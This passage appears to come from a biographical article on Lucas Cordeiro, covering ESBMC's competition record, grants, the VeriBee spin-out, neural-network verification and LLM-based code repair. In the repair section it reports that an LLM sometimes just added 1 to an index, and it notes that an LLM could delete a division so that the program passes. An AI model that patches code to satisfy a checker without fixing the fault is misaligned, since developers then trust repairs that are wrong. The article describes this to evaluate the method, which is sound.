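|---|---|---|
| 2024 | In none of the top-three lists; fourth overall according to Dantas and colleagues | First overall and in both categories |
| 2025 | Dantas and colleagues give no placing | First overall and in finding errors, second in covering branches |
| 2026 | Second in C.ReachSafety; outside the top three overall | First overall according to Dantas and colleagues |

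The Test-Comp organisers' results support FuSeBMC's strong record. In 2024, a variant called FuSeBMC-AI also came second overall and in both categories. In 2025, a rival called KLEEF beat FuSeBMC only on branch coverage.

ESBMC's record is more mixed. The SV-COMP 2024 results page lists UAutomizer, CPAchecker and UTaipan as the top three overall, so ESBMC could have come fourth, but that would not have earned it a medal. Dantas and colleagues add that ESBMC was the fastest verifier that year with a limit of 10 seconds per program, though they acknowledge that this comes from a later analysis of the data and was not a competition category.

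In SV-COMP (2026), ESBMC's best result was in C.ReachSafety, where a verifier must decide whether a program can ever reach a marked error. It scored 11,037 points against 12,866 for the winner, CPAchecker. Two older tools, VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, scored higher than both but were not ranked because they were inactive entries. ESBMC had the highest score of any tool on programs with floating-point numbers, which it could only approximate in 2012. On multi-threaded programs, the subject of Cordeiro's thesis, it scored 2,410, about half the winner's 4,630.

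The totals for his competition awards are hard to reconcile. Dantas and colleagues credit ESBMC with 43 up to 2024, 35 from SV-COMP and 8 from Test-Comp. Cordeiro gives 46 for the same years, but as his own total rather than ESBMC's. The ESBMC README gives 35 for both competitions together, probably because somebody mistook the SV-COMP figure for the combined total.

The 8 Test-Comp awards appear to be FuSeBMC's. Cordeiro reports that FuSeBMC placed in the top three twice in 2021 and three times in 2022, and its three placings in the 2024 results already bring the total to eight. The ESBMC project's list of Test-Comp awards enters the two tools together, for example as "FuSeBMC 4.2.2 / ESBMC 6.4" in 2025. This is defensible because FuSeBMC contains ESBMC, but the tools compete separately, and a chart from Test-Comp (2026) has a line for each.

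Cordeiro does not say which tools his 46 awards cover. Some may be for JBMC or other SV-COMP tools he helped write, such as Map2Check. JBMC entered SV-COMP in 2019 and came third among Java verifiers in 2021 and second in 2022 and 2024.

The 43 SV-COMP awards probably include placings in sub-categories. Dantas and colleagues count four awards for ESBMC in 2024, when it was in none of the organisers' top-three lists. In his news for 2021, Cordeiro reported one first place and four second places in sub-categories, when ESBMC came sixth of 25 overall. Some of the early awards were more substantial, with bronze medals in the overall rankings of 2012 and 2013 and a gold in one category in 2014. The awards are therefore not all medals in main categories, but they are good evidence of long and often successful participation.

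### Funding

Cordeiro gives his career total of research funding as over USD 13 million, and his University of Manchester profile repeats the figure. Dantas and colleagues give over USD 20 million and describe it as self-reported. They treat the grants they could trace in public records as better evidence, and these come to £9.3 million and €4.98 million:

| Grant | Amount | Subject | Cordeiro's role, by his own account |
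|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | £5,800,000 | CHERI hardware for online shops | Co-investigator |
| EnnCore | £1,722,000 | Security of neural networks | Principal investigator |
| SCorCH | £1,036,000 | Secure code for CHERI hardware | Co-investigator |
| SECCOM | £789,000 | Security of hardware built from several components | Principal investigator |
| ELEGANT | €4,983,250 | Data processing for connected devices | Co-investigator |

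These amounts are for whole consortia. Soteria, which Manchester shared with the online retailer THG and the University of Oxford, makes up more than 60% of the sterling total. ELEGANT had twelve partners. The funders do not publish Manchester's share of Soteria or the part that went to Cordeiro's group.

Cordeiro has led grants worth £2.5 million, or perhaps only £1.7 million, depending on whether he led SECCOM. He names himself as its principal investigator, but the University of Manchester lists a project with the same three investigators and starting year under John Goodacre, with Cordeiro as a co-investigator. He and the university both say he led EnnCore, which also paid for work by colleagues at Manchester and Liverpool.

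The full value of the five grants is about USD 17 million at recent exchange rates. The lower career total is too small to include all five at full value, though it may be out of date. The higher total is large enough to include them. Neither total can be checked from public records, because companies such as Intel and Arm rarely publish what they pay for research, and the Ethereum Foundation and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, have not disclosed the value of their grants to him.

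### VeriBee

VeriBee sells software that looks for security flaws in source code. Cordeiro founded it with Alshmrany, his former doctoral student, and Richard Allmendinger, a professor of applied AI at Manchester's business school and now the company's chief executive. They incorporated it in 2025.

Its product is based on FuSeBMC, which combines bounded model checking with fuzzing. A fuzzer quickly runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps changing those that reach new parts of the code. But if the program continues only when a 32-bit input equals one particular value, a random guess has about one chance in 4 billion of getting through. The solver used in bounded model checking can compute that value from the condition, but it works poorly on long executions, which a fuzzer can simply run.

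FuSeBMC first puts labels in the program to mark the places its tests should reach. It runs both methods for a short time and saves the most useful inputs, which its developers call smart seeds. It then runs both again from those seeds, while a component called the Tracer records the labels reached and passes promising inputs to the fuzzer. The University of Manchester describes this as the basis of VeriBee's technology.

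The idea for a company came from a project with Cheshire Software Escrow and SES Secure. An escrow firm keeps a copy of a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes out of business, so it holds a lot of code that it might want to check. The university's commercialisation office then gave the team £30,000 for a prototype, according to Alliance Manchester Business School's *Software spin-out wins funding from Innovation Factory*. The founders also went through CyberASAP, a government programme that helps academics start security companies.

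In an interview for IT Security Guru's *Next Gen Spotlights* (2026), Allmendinger said that VeriBee had raised £200,000 from a local venture capital firm and was working towards a larger round. He said VeriBee's main advantage was fewer false alarms than other security tools. FuSeBMC's design makes this plausible, because a test that actually crashes a program is hard to dismiss. But Test-Comp uses a fixed collection of C programs, so the medals are weak evidence of how the product performs on customers' code. The company has not published revenue figures.

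Cordeiro now has a financial interest in the reputation of the tools he studies, and he declares it. In their history of ESBMC, Dantas and colleagues call his roles as its lead developer and as co-founder of VeriBee a direct conflict of interest. They ask readers to consider this when judging their claims about ESBMC's abilities, competitive standing and economic impact. They also disclose that ESBMC's team wrote or maintains 26 of the history's 107 sources.

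VeriBee and the open-source ESBMC project are also financially connected, since ESBMC's README lists VeriBee among its supporters. Dantas and colleagues warn that VeriBee could develop a commercial version of ESBMC whose improvements never reach the public one. They write that the ESBMC community has not yet had to decide how to handle this.

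## Verifying neural networks and AI-written code

From 2021 Cordeiro led EnnCore, a neural network security project funded by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output by repeatedly multiplying and adding numbers and passing the intermediate results through simple activation functions. Its parameters, the numbers it multiplies by, come from training on examples, so a programmer cannot check them by reading them.

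According to UKRI's public record of the grant, the EnnCore project aimed to let designers state rules for a neural network and then prove that the network obeys them. It had three test cases: an AI system for cancer diagnosis, a medical conversational agent that had to behave ethically and legally, and a system that adjusts electricity demand to match supply. The partners were Cancer Research UK, the Christie (a cancer hospital in Manchester) and the energy company Urbanchain.

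EnnCore produced several verification tools, but there is less evidence that it helped its partners. UKRI still lists the cancer work as ongoing and says safe versions of the classification methods are "expected to be released soon".

Two of the tools deal with quantization, which means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits so that it can run on a small device. QNNVerifier (2021) checks the code of a quantized network with an SMT solver. CEG4N (2022) quantizes the network. One part looks for a smaller version of the network, and another tries to prove that the smaller version gives the same outputs as the original. If the second part finds an input on which they differ, the first part tries again. Cordeiro worked on a similar method for generating controllers at Oxford.

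### Checking the code that runs a network

Most tools for verifying neural networks treat a network as a mathematical function f on exact numbers. They try to prove that every input in some region gives an output in some other region. A common example is robustness, which means that small changes to an input c do not change the network's answer:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

Here ε is the largest change allowed, and "arg max" gives the answer with the highest score. For properties like this, the best tools can handle networks with more than a million neurons (the network's basic units).

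But a computer rounds after nearly every operation, so the program that runs does not compute f exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. SoftSign is an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.000003 is lower, at about 0.93749994. Floating-point numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as they are just below it, so when the computer adds 1 to the larger input, it has to round the sum. It rounds up, which makes the divisor slightly too big.

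An error this small is usually harmless, but errors can build up over many layers. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which these errors were large enough to invalidate many proofs about exact networks. The code can also have ordinary bugs, such as writing outside an array, which a proof about f would not reveal.

Cordeiro's group therefore translates the network into plain C, adds the permitted inputs as assumptions and the required outputs as an assertion, and gives the result to a software verifier such as ESBMC.

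### How large a network the tools can handle

Manino and colleagues, including Cordeiro, tested this approach on 912 C programs, 450 that satisfy their property and 462 that violate it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. To score the verifiers, the team had to know the right answers in advance. For functions of one 32-bit number, they tried every possible input. They built other programs so that the answer was known from the construction. For 125 of the correct programs, they relied on tools that reason about exact numbers, so a few of those answers could be wrong.

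They ran eight verifiers with the settings from SV-COMP 2024 and gave each 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

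On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC solved more than twice as many programs as ESBMC, but a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms. PeSCo's ten mistakes were more dangerous, because it reported faulty programs as safe. Four tools made no mistakes, and ESBMC solved the most programs among them. All five authors work on ESBMC, though they say they did not change it for the study.

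ESBMC did well on small parts of networks and badly on whole ones. It solved 72 of 86 programs containing a single layer, but only 38 of the 711 containing a whole network. It solved none of the 331 taken from a competition for neural-network verifiers, which contain networks of 64 to 512 neurons. In one group of specially built networks, it solved 16 of 108 programs. Ten of those had layers only four neurons wide and, by the paper's formula, fewer than 80 parameters. In the wider networks of that group, it found some errors but never proved a program correct. An LLM has billions of parameters, so these methods are very far from able to verify one.

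The researchers suspected that C standard library functions, such as the exponential, caused some of the problems. Giving the verifiers source code for these functions removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka. But the number of the 180 affected programs on which ESBMC gave a verdict fell from 66 to 54 or 35, depending on the library, probably because it had more code to analyse.

The test programs have helped improve the verifiers. In 2023 the group released an earlier collection of 607 programs, which exposed a mistake in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction. The mistake had caused many wrong verdicts, often that a faulty program was safe. On the newer collection, the number of wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero after the developers worked on the problem. Progress has been uneven since then. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version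 made no mistakes but solved only 114.

Manino and colleagues conclude that software verifiers are not ready for this job. They plan to borrow methods from the tools that work on exact numbers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder, helped pay for the study through the project "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification".

### How often AI-written code has errors

Cordeiro's other main work on AI is on code that LLMs write. In 2023 he and his colleagues published FormAI, a collection of 112,000 C programs. According to UKRI, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all of them. Some do simple things with text, and others handle encryption or manage a network. ESBMC checked each program for up to 30 seconds and found 197,800 vulnerabilities in total, with at least one in 51.24% of the programs.

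The true share is probably higher, because ESBMC followed each loop for only one pass. In *A New Era in Software Security* (2025), Tihanyi, Charalambous, Cordeiro and colleagues later rechecked 50,000 programs from FormAI, allowing 500 seconds for each and setting no limit on the number of passes. This time 63.60% were vulnerable. The most common problems were null pointers, which point to no valid memory, and calls to the C function scanf that could read more typed text than the program had set aside space for.

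These are high rates, but "vulnerable" means only that ESBMC found a property violation, and many of the programs are small exercises that nobody would deploy. The study has no matching set of human-written programs, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 wrote worse code than people do. Dantas and colleagues write that the defects resemble those in human code.

They also say that seven LLMs wrote the 112,000 programs, which conflicts with UKRI's description. They may have meant a later version of the collection. One file in the 2025 paper has a name beginning with "falcon180b", another LLM, so the programs in that study may not all be by GPT-3.5. Newer models may make errors at quite different rates.

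### Repairing code with ESBMC-AI

Cordeiro and his colleagues then had an LLM repair the errors ESBMC found. Their tool, ESBMC-AI, works in a loop:

1. ESBMC checks a program and finds a violation.
2. ESBMC-AI sends the LLM the code, the location and type of the error, and the counterexample.
3. The LLM writes a new version.
4. ESBMC checks the new version. If it fails, the LLM gets the new error report and tries again.

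One of their examples sets x to 77, y to x cubed and z to y squared. That makes z 208,598,234,889, about a hundred times the largest value that a 32-bit integer variable can hold. When the researchers asked an LLM about the program, it worked out the number correctly but said that it would fit. After it received ESBMC's report of an overflow, it switched to a larger type of integer, and the new program passed. (The first version of the paper attributes the wrong answer to GPT-4, while the 2025 version attributes the same words to GPT-3.5.)

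Charalambous, Tihanyi and colleagues presented that first version in *A New Era in Software Security* (2023). They had GPT-3.5-turbo write 1,000 short C programs, and 413 of them had a buffer overflow from scanf. One program read a word of any length into a space for ten characters. The LLM repaired it by changing "%s" to "%9s", which stops reading after nine characters and leaves room for the end marker.

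The researchers tried this kind of repair on 20 of the 413 programs and succeeded with 16. They also repaired 14 of 20 programs with invalid pointers or array accesses. These results are the source of the claim that ESBMC-AI repairs "up to 80%" of such errors. Dantas and colleagues apply the figure to a collection of 50,000 programs, but it comes from the first sample of 20.

The 2025 study is much better evidence. It used GPT-4o, and at least three people checked each repair in a sample of 1,337 programs. These are the results after one attempt:

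| Error | Programs | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the start | 182 | 174 | 96% |
| Overflow when reading a file | 241 | 220 | 91% |
| Overflow when reading typed input | 175 | 160 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80% |
| Overflow in an addition | 73 | 52 | 71% |
| Memory the program fails to release | 187 | 91 | 49% |
| Array index beyond the end | 117 | 48 | 41% |

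The shares are calculated from the counts. The paper gives slightly lower figures for typed input (90.40%) and additions (70.27%). The LLM repaired 78% of the programs in the whole sample.

Surprisingly, the two kinds of array error are at opposite ends of the table. According to Tihanyi and colleagues, an index below the start usually came from failing to check whether the program had read any input, which one extra condition fixes. For an index beyond the end, the LLM often just added 1 to a number. In one case, ESBMC reported an error with a limit of 80 before the repair and with a limit of 81 after it.

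In the automatic check, ESBMC had a ten-second limit and followed each loop for one pass, without checking whether the loop had ended. The researchers chose the short limit so that a programmer could get an answer while working, but the check would miss an error that first appears on the second pass.

GCHQ funded related work in 2023 and 2024 under the name AICodeRepair. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) combined this work with the research on neural networks. The researchers produced about 81,000 neural-network programs by automatically making small changes to existing ones, checked them for memory errors with ESBMC, and used an LLM to repair the faulty ones.

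### Invariants, requirements and agents

In a 2024 paper, Pirzada, Bhayat, Cordeiro and Reger used an LLM to suggest the loop invariants that k-induction proofs often need. They gave it the loop, the surrounding code and the property to be proved. ESBMC then tests each suggestion. Those that pass become assumptions in the proof, and the rest go back to the LLM for another attempt. When this works, ESBMC no longer has to unroll the loop completely.

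Other researchers had already combined an LLM with a verifier in *Lemur* (2023), where the LLM suggests intermediate statements about a program and the verifier checks them. Dantas and colleagues report that Lemur solved 107 tasks, while ESBMC alone solved 68. On a harder set of 47 tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC solved one. These results are good evidence for combining LLMs with verifiers, and they also show that ESBMC was weak at finding invariants on its own.

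In SpecVerify, a 2025 project with the American defence company Lockheed Martin, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated written requirements into properties, which ESBMC then checked. On nine systems that combine software with physical machinery, SpecVerify gave the right verdict for 46.5% of the requirements. That was about as good as NASA's CoCoSim tool, and SpecVerify raised fewer false alarms.

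Dantas and colleagues tested the method on nine systems from one company, and it got more than half of the requirements wrong or failed to decide them. They call the result an initial demonstration of feasibility and say that the method would need far more testing before anyone relied on it. That description fits these results better than their claim elsewhere that the approach has been validated "at scale".

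Cordeiro received a 2025 Amazon Research Award for a project combining formal methods with LLMs in ESBMC. In late April 2026, he added ESBMC checks to OpenSMA, an NVIDIA software project. The checks are harnesses, small programs that run part of the code with arbitrary inputs and specify what must be true.

Dantas and colleagues claim this made Cordeiro's group the first to use "agentic" model checking on a real industrial codebase. In this approach, LLM agents choose what to check, write the properties and interpret the results, while a verifier does the proofs. Another group published a paper on the idea three to four weeks later, using CBMC for C and a similar tool, Kani, for Rust.

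The claim that Cordeiro was first with the whole method rests on the public date of his commit, the logged change to OpenSMA's code. The commit is good evidence that he was checking NVIDIA's code with ESBMC in April 2026. It is weak evidence that he was first, because its title mentions only ESBMC harnesses, not agents, and because the other group must have started work some time before its paper came out.

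### Should the verifier decide?

In published work, Cordeiro and his co-authors argue that LLMs should be used to suggest repairs and invariants, and verifiers should be used to check whether they are correct. They reason that an LLM can write a plausible suggestion but cannot guarantee that it is right, while a verifier can check a suggestion rigorously but is poor at coming up with one.

This works best for invariants. The solver rejects false ones, so they only waste time, and the LLM can be useful even if nine in ten of its suggestions are wrong.

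Repairs are more difficult because ESBMC checks only the properties it is given, not whether the program does what it is meant to do. An LLM could fix a division by zero by deleting the division, and the program would pass. Dantas and colleagues concede that a repair that passes may still be wrong about other things the program should do, and that the guarantee often extends only to the bound. This is presumably why people read every repair in the 2025 study's sample, but doing so removes much of the benefit of automation.

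The position is weakest when the LLM also writes the specification, as in SpecVerify. Suppose that a valve must close within 2 seconds, but the LLM writes 20. ESBMC may then correctly prove that the valve closes within 20 seconds, even though it could still be too slow. ESBMC cannot detect this mistake because the LLM's specification defines what counts as correct. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete specification gives "false assurance" and that the problem is largely unsolved. They recommend that people check LLM-written specifications before a verifier uses them. This seems right, though it brings back some of the expert work that the LLM was supposed to save.

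The verifier can be wrong too, as the mistake in ESBMC's k-induction showed. Requiring witnesses, as SV-COMP does, reduces this risk, and developers could also require them for AI-written code.

The 2025 paper with Manino begins with the claim that neural network code "must be proven correct before deployment in safety-critical systems". With the tools Cordeiro and his co-authors tested, this requirement would rule out nearly every network large enough to be useful. These papers are about whether particular programs can be trusted, and do not set out his views on AI regulation or wider risks from AI.
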